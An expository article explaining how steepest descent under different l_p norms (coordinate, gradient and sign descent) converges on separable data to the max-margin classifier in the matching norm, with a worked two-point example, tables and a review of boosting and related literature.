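# Steepest descent under l_p norms and the margins its classifiers maximise

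## Why does the optimiser decide which classifier is learned?

Steepest descent is a family of methods for training a model through small, repeated changes to its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The loss measures how badly the model does on its training examples, and each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length. This direction depends on how length is measured. If length is straight-line distance, the method is ordinary gradient descent. If it is the sum of the sizes of the changes to the individual weights, the method is coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time. If it is the size of the largest change, the method is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

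On a problem with a single best answer, the choice between these methods affects little more than speed, because they all reach that answer. But when some classifier makes no training errors, infinitely many others do equally well and the loss has no minimum, so the norm used to measure length determines which classifier the weights approach. Implicit bias is an optimiser's tendency to arrive at one of many solutions that fit the training data equally well, although no term in the loss singles it out. These solutions can behave very differently on new data, and *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) argues that the choice of algorithm therefore affects how well the trained model generalises.

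### Linear classifiers and separable data

A linear classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. The result is the inner product

w·x = w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d,

and the predicted label is +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. Inputs with w·x = 0 form the decision boundary, which is a line through the origin in two dimensions and a plane in three, always at right angles to w. Many classifiers also add a constant, the intercept, to move the boundary off the origin. One can fold the intercept into w by appending a 1 to every input. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, point out that this is not quite harmless, since the intercept then counts towards the length of w, and the length of w matters to everything that follows.

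The classifier is correct on a training example x_i with label y_i when w·x_i has the same sign as y_i, that is, when y_i(w·x_i) > 0. To simplify the notation, we write z_i = y_i x_i, so w classifies every example correctly when w·z_i > 0 for every i. The data are separable if at least one w does this. We call w·z_i the score of w on example i.

Two points are enough to show most of what happens:

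z1 = (4, 1) and z2 = (1, 2).

They could come from a positive example at (4, 1) and a negative one at (−1, −2). A weight vector (a, b) separates them when 4a + b > 0 and a + 2b > 0, which is true of every direction strictly between (2, −1) and (−1, 4), a fan about 131 degrees wide. The directions (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3) all lie inside it. They agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere:

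| w | Score on z1 | Score on z2 | Label for a new input (5, −2) | Label for a new input (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5 | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| (1, 2) | 6 | 5 | +1 | −1 |
| (1, 3) | 7 | 7 | −1 | −1 |

Multiplying w by a positive constant c multiplies every score by c and changes no sign, so the classifier depends only on the direction of w. For example, (1, 1) and (100, 100) have the same decision boundary and give the same label to every input. The norm determines which direction in the fan training returns, and each of the three in the table is returned under a different norm.

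### A loss with no lowest point

The obvious loss, the number of errors, is useless for descent, because it is flat almost everywhere and has no slope to follow. Practitioners replace it with a smooth function of the score u. Two common choices are

- the exponential loss, e^(−u);
- the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)).

The total loss L(w) is the sum of these values over the training examples. (Some papers take the average, which only rescales it.) For a misclassified example with a score of −5, the exponential loss is 148 and the logistic loss is about 5. For a correctly classified example with a score of +5, the two losses are nearly equal, at 0.00674 and 0.00672, and the gap keeps shrinking as the score grows. Late in training on separable data, every score is large and positive, so most results for one loss also hold for the other.

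Both functions are positive at every finite score and fall towards zero only as the score goes to infinity. If v separates the data, all the scores c(v·z_i) grow with c, so L(cv) tends to zero. On the two points, the exponential loss is 0.057 at w = (1, 1), 0.0025 at (2, 2) and 0.000006 at (4, 4). No finite w reaches zero, so the loss has no minimiser. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, also observes that scaling up a separator lowers the loss without changing the classifier. This requires separable data. With a third point at (−1, −1), no w gets all three right. Going far in any direction then makes some score very negative, and the loss has a minimum at a finite w.

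The absence of a minimiser does not by itself show that an optimiser gets anywhere near zero loss, since it might stall at some other flat spot. Soudry and colleagues rule this out for gradient descent with a short argument. Let v be a separator and take the inner product of v with the gradient of the loss, the vector of its partial derivatives:

v·∇L(w) = Σ ℓ′(w·z_i) (v·z_i),

where ℓ′ is the slope of the chosen loss function. The slope is negative at every score, and v·z_i is positive for every example because v separates the data. Every term in the sum is therefore negative, the sum cannot be zero, and so neither can the gradient. (On the two points with the exponential loss, the gradient at w = 0 is −(5, 3), and its inner product with (1, 1) is −8.)

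Gradient descent on a smooth loss, with a small enough step, drives the gradient towards zero. This can happen only if all the slopes ℓ′(w·z_i) tend to zero, which requires every score w·z_i to go to infinity. The loss then tends to zero and the weights grow without limit. The argument needs a decreasing loss and data that some w can separate, but the loss need not be convex.

With squared error and more weights than examples, gradient descent started from zero converges to the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length. On separable data with exponential or logistic loss, the weights do not converge to a point, so Gunasekar and colleagues study their limit direction instead. This is the limit of w_t/‖w_t‖ as the number of steps t grows, where ‖w_t‖ is the length of the weight vector. As *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it, gradient descent lengthens the weights while their direction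 slowly rotates towards one particular separator. The loss could reach zero without this rotation, because an optimiser could simply stretch the first separator it happened to reach.

Finding that separator by comparing losses requires weight vectors of equal length, because any separating direction can reach a lower loss than a fixed vector if it is followed far enough. The exponential loss is 0.0018 at (1, 3) and 0.057 at (1, 1), but (1, 3) is also the longer vector. At equal length, which direction has the lower loss depends on how length is measured. If length is the largest weight, (1, 3) has length 3 and is compared with (3, 3), whose loss is 0.00012, so the direction (1, 1) is better. If length is the sum of the weights' sizes, (1, 3) has length 4 and is compared with (2, 2), whose loss is 0.0025, so (1, 3) is better.

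### Norms and their duals

A norm is a rule that assigns a length to every vector. The length must be zero only for the zero vector, must double when the vector doubles, and must obey the triangle inequality: the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. For any p ≥ 1 the l_p norm is

‖w‖_p = (|w_1|^p + … + |w_d|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the l_p norm is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and with p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest entry increasingly dominates, and in the limit the l_infinity norm is the largest absolute value. The vector (4, 1) has l_1 norm 5, l_2 norm √17 ≈ 4.12 and l_infinity norm 4. The differences can be much larger in high dimensions. A vector of 10,000 ones has norm 10,000 under l_1, 100 under l_2 and 1 under l_infinity, while a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere has norm 1 under all three. The l_1 norm therefore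 penalises spreading weight over many inputs more than the l_infinity norm does.

The unit ball of a norm is the set of vectors with length at most 1 in that norm. In the plane, the l_2 ball is a disc. The l_1 ball is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the l_infinity ball is a square with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). As p rises from 1, the diamond's sides bulge outwards, forming a circle at p = 2 and approaching the square as p goes to infinity. The boundaries of all these balls meet the axes at the same four points. The point of a ball farthest in a given direction is often a corner. Only one weight is nonzero at a corner of the l_1 ball, while all weights have the same absolute value at a corner of the l_infinity ball.

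"Best in a given direction" is what the dual norm measures. For a vector g, the dual norm is the largest inner product g·v that any v in the unit ball can achieve. Take g = (4, 1). Over the l_1 ball the best v is the corner (1, 0), which gives 4, the l_infinity norm of g. Over the l_infinity ball the best v is the corner (1, 1), which gives 5, the l_1 norm of g. In general the dual of l_p is l_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so 1 pairs with infinity and 2 pairs with itself. Hölder's inequality states the bound for vectors of any length:

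|g·v| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖v‖_p.

For the less familiar pair p = 3 and q = 3/2, again with g = (4, 1), we have ‖g‖_q = (8 + 1)^(2/3) = 9^(2/3). The vector v = (2, 1) has ‖v‖_p = (8 + 1)^(1/3) = 9^(1/3), so ‖g‖_q‖v‖_p = 9. The inner product g·v = 8 + 1 is also 9, so the bound is tight. Swapping the entries of v gives (1, 2), which has the same l_3 norm, but the inner product falls to 6.

The optimiser measures the weights and its steps in the l_p norm. Data points and gradients are paired with weights or steps only through inner products, so it is natural to measure them in the dual norm, l_q. By Hölder's inequality, a weight vector with l_p norm 1 scores at most ‖z_i‖_q on example i, and the l_q norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which a step of unit l_p length can lower the loss.

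### From boosting to arbitrary norms

The idea that training keeps choosing among classifiers that make no training errors came out of work on boosting. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, builds a classifier as a weighted vote of many simple ones, adding one in each round. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) ran it with decision trees on the standard "letter" dataset. After five trees the vote made no training errors, yet test error kept falling, from 8.4% in round 5 to 3.1% in round 1000. The margins had changed in the meantime. An example's margin is the share of the vote for the correct label minus the largest share for any wrong one. About 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5 in round 5, and none did by round 100. Since the voting weights sum to one, this margin is relative to the l_1 norm of the weights. Schapire and colleagues compared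 AdaBoost with the support vector machine, which explicitly looks for the separator with the largest l_2 margin.

*The Rate of Convergence of AdaBoost* (2011) describes AdaBoost as coordinate descent on the exponential loss, which places it in the steepest-descent family. Each voter is one coordinate of w, and each round changes one coordinate. In *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) showed that boosting approximately follows the solutions found by minimising the loss under a cap on the l_1 norm as the cap gradually rises. On separable data, that path leads to the separator with the largest l_1 margin. *Boosting with early stopping* reached the same separator in the limit of small steps. Step size matters because Rudin and colleagues constructed a dataset in 2004 on which plain AdaBoost ends with a smaller margin than the best available.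 In *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, Telgarsky (2013) proved that shrinking the steps by a constant factor brings the margin as close to the maximum as one likes, for both the logistic and exponential losses.

These results all concerned l_1. Soudry and colleagues then proved that plain gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the l_2 max-margin classifier, which is the support vector machine's solution, even though neither a norm nor a margin appears in that loss. A year later, Gunasekar and colleagues extended Telgarsky's proof strategy to steepest descent under any norm. They showed that, with the exponential loss and suitably bounded steps, training maximises the margin measured in the optimiser's own norm. Researchers are now studying the same question for the optimisers used to train large neural networks. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*,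 Fan and Szepesvári (2026) trace how a tiny constant in Adam moves it from the l_infinity margin to the l_2 margin, and *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) examines Muon, an optimiser that treats weights as matrices.

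## What does one step look like under each norm?

At a weight vector w where the loss has gradient g, a small step v changes the loss by about g·v. The lecture slides *Unconstrained minimization* define the normalised steepest descent direction as the vector of norm 1 that makes this change most negative. Under the l_p norm, the problem is to

minimise g·v subject to ‖v‖_p ≤ 1.

Allowing steps shorter than length 1 makes no difference, because lengthening a descent step makes g·v more negative. In *Metric Gradient*, Yu (2021) traces the idea to a 1945 paper by Leonid Kantorovich, who saw that the norm could be chosen freely, though many of his examples were Euclidean. The same method works for matrices, where the spectral norm gives the step that Muon is based on.

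### Solving for the step

Hölder's inequality says that g·v ≥ −‖g‖_q for every allowed v, so a step that attains −‖g‖_q must be optimal. To find it, one needs to know when Hölder's inequality is an equality, and the quickest route is Young's inequality. For non-negative numbers a and b and 1 < p < ∞,

ab ≤ a^q/q + b^p/p,

and the two sides agree only when a^q = b^p. Put a = |g_i|/‖g‖_q and b = |v_i|, with ‖v‖_p = 1, and add up over all the weights. The right-hand side comes to 1/q + 1/p = 1, which is Hölder's inequality. Equality therefore requires |v_i|^p = |g_i|^q/‖g‖_q^q for every i. Each v_i must also have the opposite sign to g_i, so that every weight contributes to the descent. Taking the p-th root, and using q/p = q − 1, gives

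v_i = −sign(g_i) |g_i|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1).

Substituting this back gives g·v = −Σ|g_i|^q / ‖g‖_q^(q−1) = −‖g‖_q. So, to first order, a unit-length step lowers the loss by the dual norm of the gradient.

If one partial derivative is r times another, its weight moves r^(q−1) times as far, where q − 1 = 1/(p − 1). At p = 2 the exponent is 1 and the step is proportional to the gradient. Below 2 the step exaggerates the differences between derivatives, and above 2 it compresses them. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Beyond ℓ2-norm and ℓ∞-norm*, point out that the exponent tends to zero as p grows, so in the limit the step depends only on the signs of the derivatives.

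### Normalised and unnormalised steps

The step above has length 1 however small the gradient is. The other common version comes from dropping the constraint and penalising length instead:

minimise g·v + ½‖v‖_p².

Write v = λu, where u has norm 1 and λ ≥ 0 is the length. For any λ, the best u is the normalised step, which leaves −λ‖g‖_q + ½λ². This is smallest at λ = ‖g‖_q. The unnormalised step is therefore the normalised step multiplied by the gradient's dual norm:

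v_i = −sign(g_i) |g_i|^(q−1) ‖g‖_q^(2−q).

At p = 2 this is simply −g, the ordinary gradient descent step. One can check the general formula with a derivative from *Faster Acceleration for Steepest Descent* (2024): the derivative of ½‖v‖_p² with respect to v_i is ‖v‖_p^(2−p) |v_i|^(p−2) v_i, and at this v it equals −g_i, as it must at a minimum. (Mirror descent with the potential ½‖w‖_p² takes the same first step from w = 0 and then follows a different path.)

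In practice, both versions multiply the step by a positive step size η. From a given w, their steps point in the same direction and differ only in length. This difference matters a good deal on separable data, because the gradient vanishes as training proceeds. For the two points z1 = (4, 1) and z2 = (1, 2) with the exponential loss, the gradient is −(5, 3) at w = 0 and −(0.0027, 0.0050) at w = (2, 2). With a fixed η, the unnormalised l_2 step is about a thousand times shorter at w = (2, 2) than at w = 0, while the normalised step has the same length at both.

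### Five norms on the same gradient

With g = −(5, 3), the formula gives the following steps.

| p | q | Normalised step | First-order decrease, ‖g‖_q | Unnormalised step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinity | (1, 0) | 5 | (5, 0) |
| 4/3 | 4 | (0.913, 0.197) | 5.15 | (4.70, 1.02) |
| 2 | 2 | (0.857, 0.514) | 5.83 | (5, 3) |
| 4 | 4/3 | (0.903, 0.761) | 6.80 | (6.14, 5.18) |
| infinity | 1 | (1, 1) | 8 | (8, 8) |

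At p = 1 the exponent q − 1 is infinite, so it is easier to solve the problem directly. The step has a total length of 1 to divide among the weights, and a unit of length lowers the loss fastest on the weight with the largest partial derivative. The whole step therefore goes to that weight, and the second weight gets nothing even though its derivative is 3. This is coordinate descent. Yu traces this greedy version to R. V. Southwell, who used it in 1935 to calculate stresses in frameworks. Its weakness is that it computes the whole gradient and then discards all but one entry. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite the difficulty of scaling it to large models as one reason for using sign descent in their neural network experiments. The computation is less of an obstacle in boosting, where the routine that proposes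 the next voter finds the largest derivative.

At p = 4/3 the exponent is 3, so the weights move in the ratio 5³ to 3³, or 125 to 27. The second weight now moves, but its share of the step is much smaller than its share of the gradient. Gradient descent, at p = 2, keeps the ratio 5 to 3. At p = 4 the exponent is 1/3, and the ratio is the cube root of 5/3, about 1.19 to 1.

At p = infinity, no weight can move by more than 1. Each weight can move by the full 1 regardless of how far the others move, so v_i = −sign(g_i). This is sign descent, and *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) derives it in the same way, with dual norm g·sign(g) = ‖g‖_1. Adam often behaves much like sign descent. The unnormalised version multiplies the signs by ‖g‖_1, but most implementations omit this factor and set the step size directly. Sign descent is appealing partly because, when many machines each compute part of a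 gradient, signs take only one bit per weight to transmit, as Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux note in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020).

The decrease in the table rises from 5 to 8 as p rises, mostly because each norm defines length 1 differently. The l_infinity unit ball contains all the others, and the step (1, 1) has Euclidean length 1.41. The larger decrease alone doesn't show that sign descent is better, because a fair comparison between norms also has to account for the curvature of the loss.

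### Ties

For 1 < p < infinity and a nonzero gradient, there is exactly one best step. For p = 1 and p = infinity there may be many, and Li, Tang and Zou prove their results for any choice among them (*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, 2026). In the plane, this is because the steps v with a given value of g·v form a line, and the best steps are the points where the most favourable line that still touches the unit ball meets it. A ball with curved sides meets that line at one point, but the diamond (p = 1) or square (p = infinity) can meet it along a whole edge.

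Coordinate descent has more than one steepest step when two partial derivatives tie for the largest absolute value. If the gradient is g = −(4, 4), the steps (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all lower the loss at rate 4. Gunasekar and colleagues allow any weighted average of the tied single-weight steps, so coordinate descent can take many paths from the same starting point.

Such ties are common because coordinate descent moves towards them. Starting from w = 0 on the two points, with very short steps of fixed length, it raises only the first weight until that weight reaches (log 3)/3 ≈ 0.366. The two partial derivatives are then equal, because the score on z1 has grown faster than the score on z2. For a weight vector (a, b), they are equal wherever 3a − b = log 3. If a is larger than this, the partial derivative with respect to b has the larger magnitude, so the next step changes b; if a is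 smaller, the next step changes a. The path therefore zigzags along this line, with about three steps in b for every step in a, so its overall direction is (1, 3) even though each step changes only one weight.

Sign descent has a tie when a partial derivative is exactly zero, for instance because some input is zero in every training example. To first order, moving that weight doesn't change the loss, so any value between −1 and 1 is a valid step. Software usually sets sign(0) to 0, so the weight doesn't move. A tiny nonzero derivative still produces a full step, so a weight whose derivative is nonzero only because of rounding error can move as far as the weight with the largest derivative. This problem doesn't arise on the two points because every entry of z1 and z2 is positive, so both derivatives are always negative and every step from zero goes along (1, 1).

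### What happens when the coordinates change

Suppose every input x is rotated to Rx before training. Any classifier w then has a counterpart Rw that makes the same predictions, since Rw·Rx = w·x. The gradient rotates too, from g to Rg, so gradient descent takes the step −ηRg, which is its old step rotated. If training starts from zero, the weights remain a rotated copy of the original weights, and every prediction is the same. This works because rotations preserve Euclidean (l_2) length. For every other p, the only linear changes of coordinates that preserve l_p length are reordering the weights and flipping their signs, and these are the changes that leave the corresponding method's predictions the same.

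Rotating the two points by 45 degrees changes the gradient at zero to −(1.41, 5.66). Coordinate descent now moves only the second of the new weights, which gives the direction (1, 1) in the original axes. Sign descent moves both new weights equally, which gives (1, 0) in the original axes. The two methods have exchanged the directions of their first steps because the l_1 unit ball is a diamond, and turning it by 45 degrees gives a square, the shape of the l_∞ unit ball. In the original axes, the ratio of the step's two components changes from 125:27 to 65:63 at p = 4/3, and from 1.19:1 to about 4.4:1 at p = 4. Gradient descent still moves in the ratio 5:3.

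This dependence on the axes is reasonable when each input has its own meaning, such as the number of times a word occurs in a document, but it is hard to justify when the inputs come from an arbitrary linear transformation.

All of the methods, including gradient descent, depend on the units of the inputs. If one input is multiplied by c, its partial derivative grows by a factor of c, so its weight moves c^(q−1) times as far relative to the others. Each unit of that weight also counts c times as much in the score, so the input's relative influence on the step grows by c^q. Switching one input from metres to centimetres multiplies its influence by 100 under sign descent, by 10,000 under gradient descent and by 100 million at p = 4/3. Coordinate descent then changes only that input's weight, unless another derivative was at least 100 times as large to begin with. Changing units this way is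 equivalent to changing the norm. Gradient descent on rescaled inputs is steepest descent in the original coordinates under a quadratic norm, (v·Pv)^(1/2), where P is a positive definite matrix. The slides *Unconstrained minimization* give the step under this norm as −P^(−1)g.

### Curvature and the size of the step

The first-order estimate is reliable only for short steps. In the table, the step (1, 1) has a predicted decrease of 8, but the loss at w = 0 is 2, and the step lowers it by 1.94. The estimate is too large because the slope flattens along the step.

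The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this bending. Along a step v, the second-order change in the loss is ½ v·Hv. For a convex loss, define the curvature β in the l_p norm as the largest value of v·Hv over all v with ‖v‖_p ≤ 1. If β bounds the curvature everywhere along the step, then

L(w + v) ≤ L(w) + g·v + ½β‖v‖_p².

Now let v be η times the unnormalised step. The loss falls by at least η(1 − βη/2)‖g‖_q², which is positive when η is below 2/β. This guarantee is best at η = 1/β, where it equals ‖g‖_q²/(2β). Yu proves a result of this form for an arbitrary norm, as do Balles and colleagues. By this guarantee, a norm is good for a given problem when the gradient is large in the dual norm and the curvature is small.

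For the two points, H at w = 0 has rows (17, 6) and (6, 5). Under l_1, the largest value of v·Hv is at the corner (1, 0) of the diamond, and under l_infinity it is at the corner (1, 1) of the square. Under l_2, it is the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the greatest curvature in any direction. Each step below raises both scores, which lowers the curvature along the step, so the bound applies.

| Norm | β | Step with η = 1/β | Guaranteed decrease | Actual decrease |
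|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 17 | (0.294, 0) | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| l_2 | 19.5 | (0.257, 0.154) | 0.87 | 1.12 |
| l_infinity | 34 | (0.235, 0.235) | 0.94 | 1.20 |

Sign descent still does better on this step, but by much less than 8 to 5, because it has twice the curvature of coordinate descent as well as a larger dual norm.

On other problems, either method can do better. Xu and Yang ran gradient descent and sign descent on a bowl-shaped loss with curvature 200 along one axis and 0.05 along the other. Gradient descent needs a step size below 0.01 to converge along the steep axis. At η = 1/200, each step closes 0.025% of the remaining distance along the flat axis, and halving that distance takes about 2,800 steps. Sign descent moves equally fast along both axes and crosses the flat one easily. On a second bowl, with curvatures 1.2 and 0.8, gradient descent converged smoothly while sign descent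 oscillated around the minimum. Xu and Yang attribute the oscillation to the fixed size of sign descent's steps. The unnormalised version's steps shrink in proportion to ‖g‖_1, and with η = 1/β it never increases the loss.

Sign descent does well on the steep bowl partly because the bowl lines up with the axes. Rotating the bowl by 45 degrees leaves its l_2 curvature at 200, but raises its l_infinity curvature from about 200 to 400 and lowers its l_1 curvature from 200 to about 100. In d dimensions the effect can be far larger. Balles and colleagues show that the l_infinity curvature is at most the sum of H's eigenvalues divided by the diagonal's share of the total absolute value of H's entries. That share can be as low as 1/d. They conclude that sign descent has the advantage over gradient descent when H is fairly concentrated on its diagonal and its largest eigenvalue is much greater than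 the average. Checking this exactly is impractical for a large model because computing the l_infinity curvature of a matrix is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known.

For the exponential loss there is a further complication: no single β works everywhere. The second derivative of e^(−u) is e^(−u) itself, which grows without limit as the score u becomes more negative. (The logistic loss does not have this problem, since its second derivative never exceeds 1/4.) Gunasekar and colleagues get round it by bounding the curvature at each w in terms of the loss there. If B is the largest dual norm ‖z_i‖_q of any training example, Hölder's inequality gives

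v·Hv = Σ e^(−w·z_i) (z_i·v)² ≤ B² L(w) ‖v‖_p².

A step size of at most 1/(B²L(w)) is therefore safe. At w = 0 on the two points, B is 4 under l_1, √17 under l_2 and 5 under l_infinity, so the limits are 1/32, 1/34 and 1/50. These are smaller than the values of 1/β in the table, but computing them requires only L(w) and B.

The limit also loosens as the loss falls. At w = (2, 2) the loss is 0.0025, and sign descent may use a step size of about 16 instead of 1/50. The gradient has shrunk along with the loss, so the largest permitted step moves each weight by about 0.12, compared with 0.16 at the start. In general ‖g‖_q is at most B·L(w), so a step within the limit never has l_p length greater than 1/B. A step size that grows in inverse proportion to the loss therefore makes the unnormalised method behave much like the normalised one, whereas with a fixed step size the steps get shorter. *Convergence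 of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows that a fixed step size is still safe for gradient descent if it is small enough at the start, because the loss then keeps falling and the curvature stays below its initial bound.

Gunasekar and colleagues also cap the step size at a fixed value. Their theorem as printed allows steps up to the larger of this cap and 1/(B²L(w)), but the proof requires the step to stay within both limits, so the bound must be the smaller of the two. Tsilivis and colleagues use the smaller in their experiments with linear models, with a cap of 100,000 and a slightly larger B to allow for perturbed inputs.

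## Which margin belongs to each norm?

The l_p margin of a weight vector w is its smallest score on any training example, divided by its l_p norm:

γ_p(w) = min_i (w·z_i) / ‖w‖_p.

Like the classifier itself, the margin depends only on the direction of w. It is positive exactly when w separates the data. The max-margin classifier for a given p is the direction with the largest l_p margin, and steepest descent under l_p approaches this direction.

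The smallest score matters because it dominates the loss once the weights are long. Scaling a direction with margin γ to l_p length c makes its smallest score cγ, so its exponential loss on n examples lies between e^(−cγ) and n·e^(−cγ). Of two directions scaled to length c, the one with the larger margin therefore has the lower loss once c exceeds (log n) divided by the difference between the margins. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, prove a more general version that also covers the logistic loss.

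At short lengths, the direction with the smaller margin can have the lower loss. On z1 = (4, 1) and z2 = (1, 2), the direction (1, 3) has l_1 margin 7/4 = 1.75 and (1, 2) has 5/3 ≈ 1.67. At l_1 length 4, (1, 2) has the lower loss, 0.0016 against 0.0018, because it gives z1 a higher score. Beyond a length of about 7.3, (1, 3) has the lower loss.

### The shortest separator

Maximising the margin is the same as finding the shortest weight vector that scores at least 1 on every example:

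minimise ‖w‖_p subject to w·z_i ≥ 1 for every i.

To see this, we can rescale any separator so that its smallest score is 1. Its margin is then 1/‖w‖_p, so the separator with the largest margin is the one with the smallest norm. For example, (1, 2) has a smallest score of 5, so it becomes (0.2, 0.4), whose l_2 norm is 0.447 = 1/2.236. The 1 in the constraint could be any positive number, but Yu (2021), in *Support Vector Machines (SVM)*, warns against zero, because w = 0 would then be the solution. Yu also notes that the perceptron, an early algorithm for training linear classifiers, uses the same constraints but has no objective, so any separator is acceptable.

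With p = 2, this problem is the support vector machine without an intercept, which is a quadratic program. With p = 1 or p = infinity, it is a linear program, meaning the objective and constraints can be written with linear functions. Standard software solves both kinds efficiently.

### Margin as distance

The l_p margin is also a distance in the space of inputs, but measured in the dual norm. Let x be a training input and v any point on the decision boundary, so that w·v = 0. By Hölder's inequality,

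|w·x| = |w·(x − v)| ≤ ‖w‖_p ‖x − v‖_q.

Every boundary point is therefore at an l_q distance of at least |w·x|/‖w‖_p from x, and some boundary point is exactly this far away. By the definition of the dual norm, there is a vector u with ‖u‖_q = 1 and w·u = ‖w‖_p. Moving from x by −(w·x/‖w‖_p)u brings w·x to zero, and the length of the move is |w·x|/‖w‖_p. For a correctly classified example, |w·x| is the score w·z, so the smallest of these distances over the training set is the l_p margin.

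An l_1 margin is thus an l_infinity distance, and an l_infinity margin is an l_1 distance. For w = (1, 3), the l_1 margin is 1.75. Subtracting 1.75 from both entries of (1, 2) gives (−0.75, 0.25), which lies on the boundary. Changing each entry by less than 1.75 cannot reach the boundary, which matters when someone tampers with inputs. For w = (1, 1), the l_infinity margin is 3. The entries of (1, 2) must change by a total of at least 3 to reach this boundary, and moving to (−2, 2) or (1, −1) achieves that minimum.

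Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, gave an explicit formula for the nearest point on a plane in any norm. He wanted to minimise the total distance of misclassified points from the plane. This is much harder than maximising the margin on separable data, because w must have norm exactly 1 and the set of such vectors is not convex. When distances are measured in l_1, the problem can be solved with two linear programs per input, but for every other l_p distance a related decision problem is NP-complete. On separable data, as Yu explains, allowing any w with norm at most 1 avoids this difficulty, because lengthening a separator only raises its scores, so the best w still has norm 1.

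Each margin involves two norms, one of the weights and one of the distance, and papers name it after either one. Rosset et al. and Gunasekar et al. use the norm of the weights, as in the definition above. *Online Learning of Approximate Maximum p-Norm Margin Classifiers with Bias*, by Ishibashi, Hatano and Takeda, uses the norm of the distance, so its 2-norm margin is the l_2 margin, but its p-norm margin for very large p is close to the l_1 margin. Tsilivis et al. use p for perturbations of the input and r for the norm of the weights. The safest way to identify a paper's margin is to check which norm of w is in the denominator.

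Papers can also scale the inputs differently. Gentile (2001), in *A New Approximate Maximal Margin Classification Algorithm*, also names the margin after the input norm, but first divides each input by its own length. This changes which classifier has the largest margin. On the two points, the l_2 max-margin direction is (1, 2) with the original inputs and about (1, 0.8) after each is scaled to Euclidean length 1.

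### The two points solved

Every entry of z1 and z2 is positive, so a negative weight would only lower the scores. We therefore need to check only directions (a, b) with both weights positive. The scores are 4a + b on z1 and a + 2b on z2.

Under l_1, we set a + b = 1, so the scores become 1 + 3a and 2 − a. The first rises with a and the second falls, so the smaller score is greatest where they are equal, at a = 1/4. The best direction is (1, 3) and the margin is 1.75.

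Under l_2, the score on z2 is at most ‖z2‖_2 = √5 for any w of length 1, by Hölder's inequality, and only the direction (1, 2) attains this bound. The score on z1 is higher in that direction, so the margin is √5 ≈ 2.236.

Under l_infinity, neither weight can exceed 1, so the score on z2 is at most 1 + 2 = 3. Only (1, 1) achieves this, and its score on z1 is 5, so the margin is 3.

The table gives the margin of each direction in each norm, with the largest margin in each column in bold.

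| w | Smallest score | l_1 margin | l_2 margin | l_infinity margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 7 | **1.75** | 2.214 | 2.333 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 1.667 | **2.236** | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 2.121 | **3** |

Each direction has the largest margin only in its own norm. Margins in different columns are not comparable, because for a fixed w the l_p norm never increases with p, so the margin never decreases from left to right. The 3 in the last column is therefore not evidence that sign descent finds a better classifier than coordinate descent. Some differences within a column are small. For example, (1, 3) has 99% of the best possible l_2 margin, but only 78% of the best l_infinity margin.

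The support vectors are the training points with the smallest score, which are the points nearest to the boundary. Both points are support vectors for (1, 3), but only z2 is one for (1, 2) and (1, 1).

This difference determines what happens at other values of p. Suppose first that z2 is the only support vector. The best w then maximises w·z2 for a given norm, and by the equality condition in Hölder's inequality its weights are proportional to the entries of z2 raised to the power q − 1. The ratio of the second weight to the first is therefore

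b/a = 2^(q−1) = 2^(1/(p−1)).

This is the solution as long as z1 scores at least as high as z2, which requires 4a + b ≥ a + 2b, or b/a ≤ 3. Since b/a = 2^(1/(p−1)), this holds when p is at least 1 + (log 2)/(log 3) ≈ 1.63.

Below that value, the formula makes b/a larger than 3. At p = 1.5 it gives (1, 4), which scores 9 on z2 but only 8 on z1. Relative to the norm, raising b/a above 3 lowers the score on z1, and reducing it below 3 lowers the score on z2. The best ratio is therefore 3, where the two scores are equal, and every p from 1 to about 1.63 has the same max-margin classifier.

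| p | b/a | Support vectors | Largest l_p margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | z1 and z2 | 1.75 |
| 4/3 | 3 | z1 and z2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | z2 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 1.26 | z2 | 2.57 |
| infinity | 1 | z2 | 3 |

As p rises past 1.63, the boundary turns steadily, and new inputs change label as it passes over them. The input (5, −2) is labelled −1 for p below about 1.76 and +1 above it. The label of (3, −2) changes in the same way at about p = 2.71.

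### The convex hull

A second way to find the largest margin starts from the data. The convex hull of the signed examples is the set of all their weighted averages,

u = Σ α_i z_i, with every α_i ≥ 0 and Σ α_i = 1.

For two examples, it is the line segment between them. Take any w with ‖w‖_p = 1 and any u in the hull. The score w·u is a weighted average of the scores w·z_i, so it is at least as large as the smallest of them. By Hölder's inequality it is at most ‖u‖_q. Together these give

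min_i w·z_i ≤ w·u ≤ ‖u‖_q.

No l_p margin can therefore exceed the l_q norm of any point in the hull. In fact, the largest margin equals the smallest such norm:

max over w of γ_p(w) = min over u in the hull of ‖u‖_q.

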